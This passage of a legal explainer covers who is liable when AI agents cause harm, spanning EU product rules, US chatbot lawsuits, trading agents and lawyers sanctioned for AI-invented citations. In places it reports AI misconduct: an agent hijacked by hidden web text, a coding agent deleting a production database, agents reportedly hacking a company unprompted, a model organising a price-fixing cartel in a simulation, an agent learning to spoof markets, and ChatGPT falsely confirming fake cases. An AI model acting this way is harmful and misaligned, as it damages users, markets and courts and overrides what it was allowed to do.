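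Average accuracy may not be a good answer, though. A symptom checker could be right 99% of the time and still miss most heart attacks in women under 40. Disclosure would let the claimant's expert look for such patterns, which a single patient could not find alone.

### Updates, learning and hackers

A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under the European Union's new rules, a manufacturer cannot use this defence if the defect came from software, an update or a missing safety update within its control. A developer that can still send updates has that control. If an update makes an AI agent start ignoring drug allergies, the developer cannot escape liability by showing that the agent was safe when it went on sale.

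The recitals, which explain the law's purpose, apply the same reasoning to learned behaviour. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for any harm that behaviour causes. An agent's autonomy is therefore a weak defence for its developer in Europe, even without a statute like California's AB 316.

The developer can still use the development risk defence, which applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the product was under the developer's control. A developer could argue that no known test would have revealed a rare failure, but the defence becomes much harder to use once researchers publish a way to provoke that failure. Reed Smith notes that Finland excludes the defence.

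A hacker's involvement does not reduce what a developer owes the victim if the product was defective. This rule could apply when hidden text on a web page hijacks an AI agent and someone gets hurt, if the agent was less secure than the public was entitled to expect. The court can reduce the compensation if the victim was also at fault, for example by carelessly failing to install an update.

### Why a bad booking is outside and a misdiagnosis can be inside

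Article 6 covers only death and personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used only for work and data used for work even part of the time. Only human beings can claim, although an insurer that has paid a victim can take over the victim's claim.

A traveller whose AI agent buys a $1,140 ticket for the wrong day has only lost money. This is pure economic loss, which is not among these losses and, according to the recitals, should not trigger liability by itself. The same is true of an investor whose AI agent sells at the wrong moment. Both also face a second problem, because a defect is defined by the product's safety and not by how well it does its job, so a tool that books badly may not be defective.

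A patient, by contrast, has a personal injury if an AI agent misreads a scan and the delay lets a tumour spread. The patient can claim the financial losses that result from the injury, such as lost wages and medical bills, and can claim for pain if national law allows.

The developer might reply that a diagnosis is information, which the recitals exclude from the definition of a product. That exclusion fits an e-book that gives a wrong dosage. It fits an AI agent less well, because the software produced the diagnosis by running, and under the recitals software can cause damage "through its execution". Courts will still have to decide how far the exclusion extends. If an AI agent only summarises a medical textbook, a court could treat its output as information, and the patient's product liability claim would then fail.

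Whether a victim can claim for lost data under these rules also depends on who they are and how they used the data. If an AI agent deletes someone's only copies of their family photographs, they can claim for any financial loss, including the cost of recovery. PocketOS, whose coding agent deleted its production database, could not claim because it is a company and used the data for business.

### Late national laws

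EU directives take effect through national legislation, and an injured person generally cannot sue a private company under a directive alone. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to pass their laws. In late summer, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith. Twelve others had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress.

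*Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reported on 1 December that Germany's new rules would cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria had consulted on a draft until 12 November, but its government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026). Until a state that has missed the deadline changes its law, its courts have to interpret the old law in line with the new EU rules as far as they can, which is a less certain basis for a claim over software.

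National laws may also differ where the EU meant them to match. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that could make it easier for claimants to show excessive difficulties. Reed Smith thinks courts may have to decide whether EU law allows this.

### The directive that Europe withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have helped people who sue under national fault rules by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume a causal link in some cases. It would not have created strict liability. But it covered more than injury and property damage, so it could have helped some people who had lost only money, if national law already gave them a claim.

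The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the European Parliament returned to the subject in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba, a Socialist vice-president, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the proposal to be revived. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted a new act that also covers the development and testing of AI. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, answered that the AI Act already gives Europe a full set of rules.

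*Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, had taken the same position at a summit in Dublin that month. The AI Act can lead to fines and may prevent some harm, but a fine does not compensate the victim. The critics are therefore right that there is a gap, but bringing back the 2022 proposal would fill only part of it. A traveller with the wrong ticket would still have to find a national rule that makes someone liable for her lost money.

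### American courts since Garcia

American courts have traditionally hesitated to call software a product because it is not tangible. In the leading AI case, *Garcia v Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued Google and the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go ahead, as Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* (2025) reported. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in its conversations.

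The ruling allowed the case to continue but did not decide whether the app was defective. The parties settled before the court reached that question, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. The judge also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech protected by the First Amendment.

Most of the later cases are still at an early stage too. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT had caused psychological harm, including by reinforcing delusions and suicidal thoughts. The cases are titled "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", but according to the National Law Review, OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its filings. If a court accepts that description, the strict liability claims could fail, and the plaintiffs would then have to prove negligence.

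In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful death suit against OpenAI over two deaths (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). In a May motion, Google argued that product liability is unsuitable for a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). OpenAI has also asked a Florida court to throw out a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

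Litigation over social media suggests that plaintiffs can win without settling what counts as a product. A California court held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products for this purpose but let negligence claims proceed. In March 2026 a jury found that the companies behind Instagram and YouTube had been negligent in designing and operating their platforms (McWaters and Stubblefield 2026). Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* calls the verdict a watershed that applied "product liability logic" to algorithms. That may be so, but the plaintiff still had to prove negligence, which strict liability would not have required.

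The distinction in *Garcia* should help people harmed by AI agents, because a payment or a deleted file looks much less like an expression of ideas than a conversation does. Diagnosis is a harder case. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports that a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. OpenAI could call the advice expression, so the pastor would do better to focus on design, for instance by arguing that the software should have sent a user with his symptoms to a doctor.

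### When only money is lost in America

The economic loss rule would defeat most product liability claims over a wrong booking or a mistaken trade, even if every American court treated AI agents as products. Musser (2025) confirms in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that tort law generally does not make developers pay for economic losses caused by bad code.

The economic loss rule does not protect a maker whose product damages other property (MWL, *Economic Loss Doctrine Chart*, 2018). If an AI agent switches off a restaurant's freezer and $5,000 of food spoils, the owner can bring a tort claim for the food. If the same agent orders $5,000 of fish that nobody needs, the owner probably cannot. This may seem arbitrary, since the losses are equal and could come from the same software error. The usual justification, that the owner could have bargained over the risk, is less convincing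 when the service was available only on standard terms.

Ramakrishnan would relax the rule where a model causes economic harm through behavior much like serious human wrongdoing. An AI agent that lied to a supplier or drained an account might qualify, but one that misread "3/4" would not.

Some torts already protect interests other than physical safety. In July 2026 a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck pursue a defamation claim against Google over its Bard chatbot (Claims Journal, 2026). Starbuck alleges that Bard spread false sexual assault accusations about him. A developer could also face a misrepresentation claim if, for example, it told buyers that its AI agent could never exceed a budget, knowing this was false.

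### General-purpose models in England

According to the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's legal statement, developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable in negligence for downstream harm they could not have foreseen. A developer may have millions of users and know nothing about most of the products other firms build on its model. If a small firm connects a general model to an insulin pump without telling the developer, the small firm is a much more obvious defendant because it chose that use.

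The developer's legal defense weakens as it learns more about how its model is used and how it fails. A company that advertises its model for medical use, or receives repeated reports of the same dangerous error, can hardly claim that a resulting injury was unforeseeable. The same is true of a company that sells a finished agent for a specific task, because it chose the task.

English claimants cannot easily avoid the foreseeability problem through strict liability, since the Consumer Protection Act probably does not cover standalone software. But Northern Ireland has to implement the EU's new rules even though it is outside the EU, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. A patient in Belfast may therefore be able to sue a developer without proving fault when a patient in London, injured by the same AI agent, could not.

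### What developers' contracts can exclude

Standard software terms often limit what a customer can recover. Under a disclaimer, the vendor supplies the software "as is", so an error may not be a breach. Another clause makes the customer responsible for how they use the software. A cap limits total damages, often to a fixed sum or the fees the customer recently paid, and a separate exclusion may rule out indirect losses such as missed profits.

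If a consumer pays $20 a month for an AI agent and the terms cap damages at a year's fees, they could recover at most $240 for a $1,140 ticket. A business paying $5,000 a month under the same formula could recover up to $60,000, so a cap based on fees leaves small customers with much less protection than large ones.

Business contracts also contain indemnities, in which one side promises to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. Who is protected, and against which claims, depends on the terms. AI developers have offered business customers indemnities for copyright claims, for example, but these do not help a travel site whose AI agent booked the wrong hotel. An indemnity can also require the deployer to pay if its own customers sue the developer.

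Courts do not enforce every such clause. Under Europe's new product liability rules, neither a contract nor national law can limit what an injured person recovers. In England, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence. Its terms must also be fair to consumers, and many of its standard exclusions must be reasonable even when the customer is another business. American courts give companies more freedom, but they can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, and California law does not let a company contract out of liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. A cap also generally binds only people who agreed to it, so it would not limit a claim by a pedestrian or a defamed software maintainer.

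These limits mostly help people with physical injuries or consumers with standard contracts. A court will probably enforce a cap that two companies negotiated with lawyers present.

### A $50,000 loss with a $10,000 cap

A furniture shop uses a purchasing service whose AI agent orders $50,000 of custom fabric in the wrong colour. The supplier will not take the fabric back and nobody else wants it. The purchasing service is the deployer, and it licenses the agent from a developer whose contract caps damages at $10,000. In this example, the agent's error breaches both the deployer's contract with the shop and the developer's contract with the deployer.

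| Terms of the contracts | Shop bears | Deployer bears | Developer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer has a cap, of $10,000 | $0 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| The deployer and the developer each have a $10,000 cap | $40,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| The deployer has a $10,000 cap and the developer a $2,000 cap | $40,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 |

If the deployer has no cap of its own, it pays the shop in full and can recover only $10,000 from the developer. A careful deployer will therefore copy the developer's cap into its own terms, which leaves the shop to bear the remaining $40,000. If a court then strikes out the deployer's cap as unfair, the deployer bears the $40,000 instead, because the developer's cap is in a different contract and may well still apply.

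The disclaimer can matter more than the cap. If the developer promised only to supply the software "as is", the deployer may be unable to prove a breach and so recover nothing. If the deployer has gone bankrupt, the shop may recover little from it, and the economic loss rule will usually block the shop's negligence claim against the developer.

If the $50,000 is a European patient's loss from an injury caused by a defective AI agent, the patient can recover all of it from the developer despite the cap. If the deployer sold the agent under its own name, the patient could claim the full amount from the deployer instead. The deployer would then seek a contribution from the developer, and the $10,000 cap might still limit that claim, because the EU rule against caps protects only the injured person. The patient's choice of defendant could therefore determine which company has to pursue the other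 for the remaining $40,000.

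## Who bears the loss when an agent trades or manages investments?

A client can usually recover an investment loss only from a firm that took responsibility for choosing the investments. A loss alone is not enough, because markets fall and few firms promise a return. When an AI agent makes the trades, recovery depends mostly on whether a regulated firm ran the agent or merely let the client connect it to an account.

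Suppose a retired teacher wants her $200,000 invested at low risk. An AI agent borrows another $200,000 against the account and puts all $400,000 into technology shares, which fall by 15%, so she loses $60,000. A suitable portfolio, mostly of short-dated bonds, would have fallen by 4% over the same months and cost her $8,000.

Courts try to put a claimant where she would have been without the wrong, so her damages would be about $52,000, the difference between the $192,000 she would have with the suitable portfolio and the $140,000 she has. In *Miley v Oppenheimer* (1981), about a broker who traded excessively in a client's account, a US appeals court approved a similar comparison with the general market. If the suitable portfolio had gained $4,000 instead, her damages would be $64,000. Her damages could be lower if she saw the borrowing on a statement when she was only $20,000 down and did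 nothing, since the firm would argue that she could have avoided the later losses.

### What advisers and brokers offer

Some clients pay a regulated adviser that uses software to manage their account. Betterment, Wealthfront and Charles Schwab have offered this for a decade or more, mainly with programs that follow fixed rules. Banks have been slower to put AI agents in charge of customers' money. In December 2025 NatWest was testing them on complaints, and JPMorgan was using them for back-office work, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025).

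Other clients keep their own brokerage account and let an AI agent place orders in it. Robinhood, an American broker with about 29 million customers, began letting customers connect outside AI agents in May 2026. In late September it added agents to its own app that run on OpenAI or Anthropic models (Roberts, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, 2026). A customer can ask an agent for $200 of Ford shares or set up a strategy that trades overnight. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect AI agents.

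Robinhood keeps the AI agent's money in a separate account and lets customers limit the size of trades. Customers must approve each trade unless they turn approvals off, according to 卜's *睡着觉也能炒股*. Finder reports that about 200,000 customers had opened such accounts and traded more than $1.6 billion through them.

Robinhood's terms put the risk on the customer. Its *Agentic Trading overview* states, "You are ultimately responsible for the trades your AI agent places", and *Put institutional power to work* adds that Robinhood does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside AI agents.

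Many people also take financial advice from a general assistant whose developer is not a regulated adviser. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) reports that about 26% of British adults trust tools such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for this, though few realise that the usual routes to compensation will not apply. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's conduct regulator for finance, commissioned the review. If a customer connects a general assistant to a brokerage account, the broker and the developer may have different obligations to her.

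### When an adviser's AI agent manages the money

An American investment adviser is a fiduciary, meaning it must put the client's interests ahead of its own. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, interprets this to include a duty of care, which requires the adviser to make reasonable inquiries about the client's goals and give advice that fits them. The adviser and client can narrow the scope of the adviser's work by contract, but the client cannot waive the fiduciary duty altogether. The duty applies equally whether a person or a program picks the shares.

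The teacher would therefore have a strong claim against an adviser who knew that she wanted low risk. She could not claim damages under the Investment Advisers Act, because the Supreme Court held in *Transamerica v Lewis* (1979) that clients can use it only to cancel the contract and recover what they paid under it. She would instead sue under state law for breach of fiduciary duty or negligence. The economic loss rule should not bar her claim, because she is suing her own professional adviser. The adviser would owe her the $52,000 and could try to recover it from the developer, subject to any cap in its contract with the developer.

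In Britain and the EU, a firm that manages a client's portfolio must check that its decisions suit her goals, her tolerance for risk and her ability to bear losses. Under EU rules, automating the service does not reduce the firm's responsibility for this check, and Britain kept that principle after leaving the EU. A British client can sue a firm for breaking the suitability rules, or complain for free to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation. She cannot sue for breach of the Consumer Duty, a broader Financial Conduct Authority requirement that firms deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

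Mills found that these rules work well while people still make the decisions, but expected problems once AI acts continuously. One consent at the start may not cover thousands of small decisions, and the client may lose money before she notices. British rules also make named senior managers personally accountable, and firms want to know what "reasonable steps" a manager must take to control an AI agent. In November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers (Professional Adviser, *FCA warning on agentic AI*, 2026), even if another company supplied the technology (Business Quarter, *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI*, 2026).

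### What automated advisers have paid

The SEC has mostly punished automated advisers for what they told clients or failed to tell them, rather than for bad trades. In 2011 it charged AXA Rosenberg, a fund manager that invested with a computer model, with hiding a coding error that had disabled part of the model's risk controls. Managers learned of the error in 2009, but a senior official told colleagues to keep quiet. The firm paid clients $217 million for their losses and also paid a $25 million penalty.

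Wealthfront paid $250,000 in 2018 because it had told clients it would watch for trades that could cancel their tax savings, but had not done so. Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 over an automated service that kept a large share of clients' money in cash. It had not disclosed that, based on its own analysis, it expected this to lower returns in most market conditions. Betterment paid $9 million in 2023 over undisclosed changes and coding errors in its tax service, which had cost roughly 25,000 accounts about $4 million in potential tax benefits.

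In 2025 the SEC brought a case against the investment firm Two Sigma that relied more directly on poor control of software. Employees had found by 2019 that colleagues could change trading models without approval, but the firm did not fix the weakness until 2023. In the meantime, one employee altered several models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that lost money and paid $90 million in penalties. The case is probably the best guide to how the SEC would treat an adviser that knew its AI agent could ignore a risk limit.

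The best-known private dispute in Britain is *Tyndaris v MMWWVWM*. Li Kin-kan, a Hong Kong businessman, hired the investment manager Tyndaris through his company MMWWVWM to run an account using a computer system called K1. K1 analysed news and social media to predict American share prices, and its orders went to a broker without a person choosing each trade. Li put in about $250 million, and borrowing brought the total available to about $2.5 billion. In February 2018 the account lost more than $20 million in a day.

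MMWWVWM stopped the trading. Tyndaris sued for about $3 million in unpaid fees, and MMWWVWM counterclaimed for about $23 million, alleging that Tyndaris had exaggerated what K1 could do and had not tested it properly. The parties settled before trial, so no judge decided how much testing a manager owes its client. The pleadings still show a practical way to bring such a claim, because MMWWVWM did not need to explain why K1 made a particular trade if it could prove that a human salesperson had misdescribed the system.

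### When the client uses a broker's account

American brokers owe their customers less than advisers do. Since 2020, Regulation Best Interest has required brokers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they recommend an investment or strategy. This duty does not apply to a broker that only carries out orders.

If the teacher connected her own AI agent to a broker and turned off approvals, she would probably bear the whole $60,000 loss. Her best argument would be that the broker's system failed, for example by sending the orders without her approval even though she had left approvals on. That would break the broker's promise to her.

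Her case would be stronger if the broker supplied the AI agent. According to Roberts, Robinhood maintains that hosting AI agents is not financial advice and that acting on one is like asking the internet or a friend. Robinhood wrote its *AI Agent Agreement* for employees testing the product, and the public terms may differ. The agreement describes the AI agent as carrying out strategies that the user configures, and it excludes liability for investment losses as far as the law allows.

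This position faces two good objections. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that oversees American brokers, has long held that the more closely a message is tailored to a particular customer, the more likely it is to be a recommendation. By that test, a strategy proposed for the teacher by an AI agent that remembers her holdings is more likely to be a recommendation than the results of an internet search. In 2019 the SEC also took the view that a broker with unlimited discretion over a customer's account generally counts as an investment adviser. Robinhood could answer that its customers set limits, so the AI agent's discretion is not unlimited. That answer is convincing when a customer tells the agent to buy $200 of Ford shares, but much less so when she tells it to "invest this at low risk".

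The teacher could not sue for damages under Regulation Best Interest or FINRA's rules. She would normally have to take the broker to arbitration, where she could use a breach of those rules as evidence of negligence.

American regulators have not settled who counts as the adviser when an AI agent trades. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell think it could be the developer, the platform or a firm that licenses the tool to users, and they expect the SEC to decide case by case (LexBlog, *Agents at the Gate*, 2026). In February 2026 Brian Daly, who heads the SEC's investment management division, acknowledged that it was unclear whether AI tools give investment advice (Vigilant, *SEC Director of IM Discusses AI in Investment Management*, 2026). In June Democratic members of Congress asked the SEC's chair what brokers and AI developers are legally responsible for (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *Foster, Sherman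 Seek Regulatory Clarity on Agentic AI Trading*, 2026). By October Daly was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI (The Professions Cloud, *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance*, 2026).

In its annual oversight report of 7 December 2026, FINRA suggested that firms keep AI agents out of trading, payment and account-modification systems, log what the agents do, and decide who can shut them down (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). These are suggestions, and a broker that sells an AI trading agent cannot follow the first one. But a customer's lawyer could cite them in arbitration to show that the broker knew about the risk.

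### When the developer is not a regulated adviser

An American client has little chance of recovering $52,000 from the developer of a general assistant. The economic loss rule will probably defeat a negligence claim, and the developer's terms may limit a contract claim to a few hundred dollars in fees.

The investor could argue that the developer is an unregistered adviser. The Investment Advisers Act covers anyone whose business is advising others about securities for pay. In *Lowe v SEC* (1985) the Supreme Court exempted publishers of impersonal newsletters, but an assistant that asks about her savings and proposes trades gives personal advice. The developer could reply that it sells a general tool and is not in the business of investment advice. Even if she won, *Transamerica* would limit her to cancelling the contract and recovering her subscription fees.

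English law may be much more generous. A company that gives personal investment advice as a business generally needs FCA authorisation. If a client makes an agreement with an authorised firm because of what an unauthorised adviser said, section 27 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 lets the client cancel the agreement and claim compensation from the firm. In *Adams v Options* (2021), an unauthorised salesman had persuaded a lorry driver to move his pension and buy storage units. The Court of Appeal applied section 27 to the pension provider, which had not given the advice but had accepted business from the salesman.

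A British client might therefore recover from the broker if an unauthorised assistant persuaded her to open a leveraged account, though no court appears to have applied section 27 to AI. She would have to show that the developer had carried on a regulated activity. Even then, a judge can enforce the agreement if that is fair, for instance because the broker knew nothing about the assistant. A broker that invites customers to connect general assistants would find it harder to argue that it did not know.

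Mills recommended that the FCA examine where regulation should begin for these tools. The FCA will do so within three to six months, according to A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review*. In November the FCA told technology companies that whenever they add features, they should reassess whether they need authorisation, because an app that starts by presenting information may later arrange investments.

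| Arrangement | The teacher's best claim | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| An adviser's AI agent manages the account | Breach of fiduciary duty, or unsuitable management | About $52,000 from the adviser |
| Her own AI agent trades through a broker | The broker's system ignored a setting | Usually nothing, unless the system failed |
| The broker's AI agent trades for her | The broker recommended the strategy or acted as an adviser | Unsettled, up to $52,000 from the broker |
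| An unregulated assistant chooses the investments | In America, breach of contract; in England, unauthorised advice | In America, rarely more than her fees; in England, possibly compensation from the broker |

### Trading limits and Knight Capital

Brokers must also check orders before they reach an exchange. Under the SEC's Market Access Rule (15c3-5), adopted in 2010, a broker with direct access to a market needs automatic controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits and orders whose price, size or repetition suggests a mistake. The broker must control these checks itself, so it cannot leave them to a customer's AI agent.

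Knight Capital, then one of the largest traders of American shares, broke this rule on 1 August 2012. A technician had installed new code on only seven of Knight's eight order-routing servers. When the market opened, the eighth server ran an old function that kept sending orders after Knight had already filled the customers' orders. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight lost over $460 million.

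Knight bore almost all of that loss because the exchange cancelled trades in only six stocks, the ones whose prices had moved most. As in *Quoine v B2C2*, a malfunction did not by itself undo the deals. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight a further $12 million in its first order under the Market Access Rule. Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before trading began, but nobody acted on them. Knight also had no control comparing the orders leaving its servers with those its customers had placed. One account had a $2 million position limit, but exceeding it did not stop the trading.

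Britain and the EU require firms that trade by algorithm to have similar controls, including testing, live monitoring and a "kill" function that cancels all open orders. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but accidentally created a $444 billion order. Automatic controls blocked $255 billion of it, but Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. Regulators fined the bank almost £62 million in 2024. The trader had been able to override a pop-up warning, which is one reason to prefer limits that neither a person nor an AI agent can override.

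These controls would not have blocked the teacher's order. American margin rules generally let a customer with $200,000 buy $400,000 of shares, so her order was within the credit limit and looked like an ordinary purchase. The Market Access Rule protects brokers and markets from runaway orders but does not require the broker to check whether a trade suits the customer.

### Market manipulation that nobody ordered

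An AI agent could also break market rules while pursuing a lawful goal. Suppose a user tells an agent to make as much money as possible trading wheat futures. It learns that large buy orders push the price up, so it places them, sells at the higher price and cancels the buy orders before anyone can fill them. This is spoofing, which American law defines as placing an order "with the intent to cancel" it before execution, but the user had no such intent.

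Courts have convicted people who spoofed through software. In 2015 a jury found Michael Coscia guilty over a program that placed large orders and withdrew them within a fraction of a second. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as a decoy. If an AI agent discovers spoofing for itself, there is no such instruction to show intent. Fraud and many other manipulation offences also require intent or recklessness, and lawyers at Husch Blackwell think it is unclear who, if anyone, has either when software makes the decision.

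A user who reads the log, sees the cancelled orders and leaves the AI agent running is in a much worse position, because a prosecutor can then argue that the user intended the pattern to continue. A user who ignored obvious warnings might be reckless, which is enough for some offences but not for spoofing. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Joseph Hall of the law firm Davis Polk responds to an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another company without human instruction, and asks what could replace intent when no person is behind a financial crime.

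European and British regulators have an easier task because their civil rules generally do not require intent. The rules prohibit orders that give, or are likely to give, false or misleading signals about supply, demand or price. In *Winterflood* (2010), the English Court of Appeal upheld penalties against a firm that had not set out to mislead the market. The firm that deployed the wheat-trading AI agent could therefore have to pay a civil penalty even if nobody there knew what the agent was doing.

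American regulators would more likely charge the firm with failing to supervise than with fraud. Some supervision provisions assume a human wrongdoer. The SEC, for example, can punish a broker for failing to supervise "another person" who breaks the law, and software is not a person. The Market Access Rule avoids this problem because a broker breaks it by having inadequate controls, as Knight did. FINRA also requires a working system of supervision, and Snell & Wilmer argue in *FINRA's 2026 Oversight Report Signals a Supervisory Reckoning for Autonomous AI* that a firm's obligations change materially once its AI can act instead of only drafting text. A supervision charge carries a lighter penalty than a fraud conviction, but the regulator has to prove much less.

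Robinhood's employee agreement makes the user fully responsible for any manipulative trading by the AI agent, "regardless of whether you intended it". This clause might let Robinhood recover some costs from the user, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent, and Robinhood would still have its own duty to supervise.

### What experiments with trading agents have found

Recent experiments suggest that trading programs could realistically cause harm without being instructed to. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market in which several programs learned to trade by trial and error. The programs could not communicate and nobody told them to cooperate, but they learned to trade less aggressively against each other and earned more than they would have under competition. In some settings, each program learned to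 punish rivals that traded more aggressively. In others, they all gave up aggressive strategies for good after a few bad results.

Neither pattern involves an intention to deceive or the agreement that competition law usually requires. The result comes from simple learning programs in a simulated market, so it does not show that AI agents built on language models collude on real exchanges.

Language models have colluded more openly in simulated vending-machine businesses, which Andon Labs uses to test AI agents. In February 2026 the company reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had persuaded its competitors to fix prices. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, but its instructions did not mention a cartel. It made the arrangement in written messages that a regulator could read, whereas the learning programs in the market simulation left only a record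 of their trades.

A test with real money is closer to the teacher's case. In autumn 2025 the company Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each to trade cryptocurrency derivatives, with borrowing allowed. After about two weeks, two had made money and the other four had lost between 31% and 63%. This was one short contest in a volatile market, with models that developers have since replaced, so it is weak evidence of which model trades best. But the losses make it harder for an adviser or broker that lets an AI agent borrow against a client's savings to argue that nobody could have foreseen a 30% loss.

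## Who answers for a legal document that no lawyer checked?

A lawyer answers for any document she signs or sends out as her own work, whether or not she read it. A layperson who relies on an AI agent with no lawyer involved usually bears any loss from its mistakes herself, because the software company seldom takes on a lawyer's duties and its terms limit what it has to pay.

### What a lawyer's signature means

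In American federal civil cases, a lawyer who presents a paper to the court certifies under Rule 11 that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports her position. In *Pavelic & LeFlore v Marvel* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the signer bears this responsibility personally and cannot delegate it. A junior colleague or an AI agent can write the brief, but the signer still has to check it.

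An AI agent might file a brief as well as draft it. Under the federal rules, a filing through a lawyer's electronic account counts as signed by her if her name is in the signature block and she authorised the filing. A lawyer who gave an agent standing permission to file would struggle to disown a brief it filed without her review. She would have a better argument if she had only asked for a draft, but she would have to explain why the agent had her password.

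The American Bar Association applied its model conduct rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024. Lawyers must carefully review any output they use in court, and managers must set policies and supervise their staff, according to the *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* from Vaquill, a legal data company. The amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, so a summary of the firm's own emails may need less than a list of court decisions.

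England's conduct rules forbid barristers and solicitors from misleading the court, though it has no exact equivalent of Rule 11. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court said that lawyers who rely on AI research are responsible for it, just as they are when they rely on a trainee's work.

### From a $5,000 fine to suspension

The first well-known case was *Mata v Avianca* (2023), in New York. Mata had sued the airline over an injury on a flight, and his lawyers used ChatGPT to research a brief that cited at least six nonexistent decisions. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it had answered yes. When Avianca could not find the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies, which ChatGPT had also generated. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records that the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and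 to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. The judge punished them mainly for defending the cases after the other side had questioned them.

*Ayinde* dealt with two English cases together. In one, a barrister representing a homeless man against Haringey council cited five invented decisions. She denied using AI, but the judges concluded that she had either used it or made the cases up deliberately. An earlier judge had ordered her and the law centre that instructed her to pay £2,000 each towards the council's costs. In the other, a claim for about £89 million, 18 of the 45 cited cases did not exist. The client had done the research with AI, and his solicitor had relied on it. The judges referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that, in the worst cases, lawyers could face contempt proceedings or a police investigation.

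American penalties have grown since *Mata*. The largest Vaquill found is $110,204, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v Wisnovsky*. The court imposed $500 for each of 15 invented cases and $1,000 for false quotations from each of eight real authorities, and in March 2026 it added $94,704 for the other side's legal fees. The lawyers had deleted the fake citations from their briefs but kept the legal claims those citations supposedly supported, which the judge called a "coverup". The court also dismissed their side's claims for good. Also in March 2026, a federal appeals court fined two lawyers $15,000 each in *Whiting v City of Athens* and made them pay their opponents' fees for the appeal.

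A suspension can harm a lawyer much more than a fine. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers from practising before it for six months and fined each $2,500, largely because they had not been honest with the court about AI. Law graduates without licences had written the arguments, and the lawyers had not checked the citations. The immigration appeals board then also suspended one of the lawyers from the immigration courts, as Mullane (2026) explains in *Matter of Mike Singh Sethi, Attorney*.

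Five days after *Lnu*, a judge in Mississippi removed all four lawyers from a case in which both sides had cited invented decisions, and barred two of them from the district for two years, according to the law firm Steptoe. The other two had not written the filings but had not reviewed them either. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes another case, in which a law clerk caught invented quotations in a first draft. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. Seven bad quotations remained, and the judge fined him $1,000.

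In nearly all these cases, a person took text from an AI tool and filed it. The signer's duty should be much the same when an AI agent files by itself. The signer may have one less excuse, though, because a lawyer who lets an agent file has chosen in advance not to check the document.

### Sanctions, malpractice and discipline

A sanction usually goes to the court or the opponent, so the client receives nothing. To recover her loss, the client has to sue for malpractice (professional negligence) and prove that the lawyer's carelessness made her worse off. Discipline protects future clients by restricting or ending the lawyer's right to practise.

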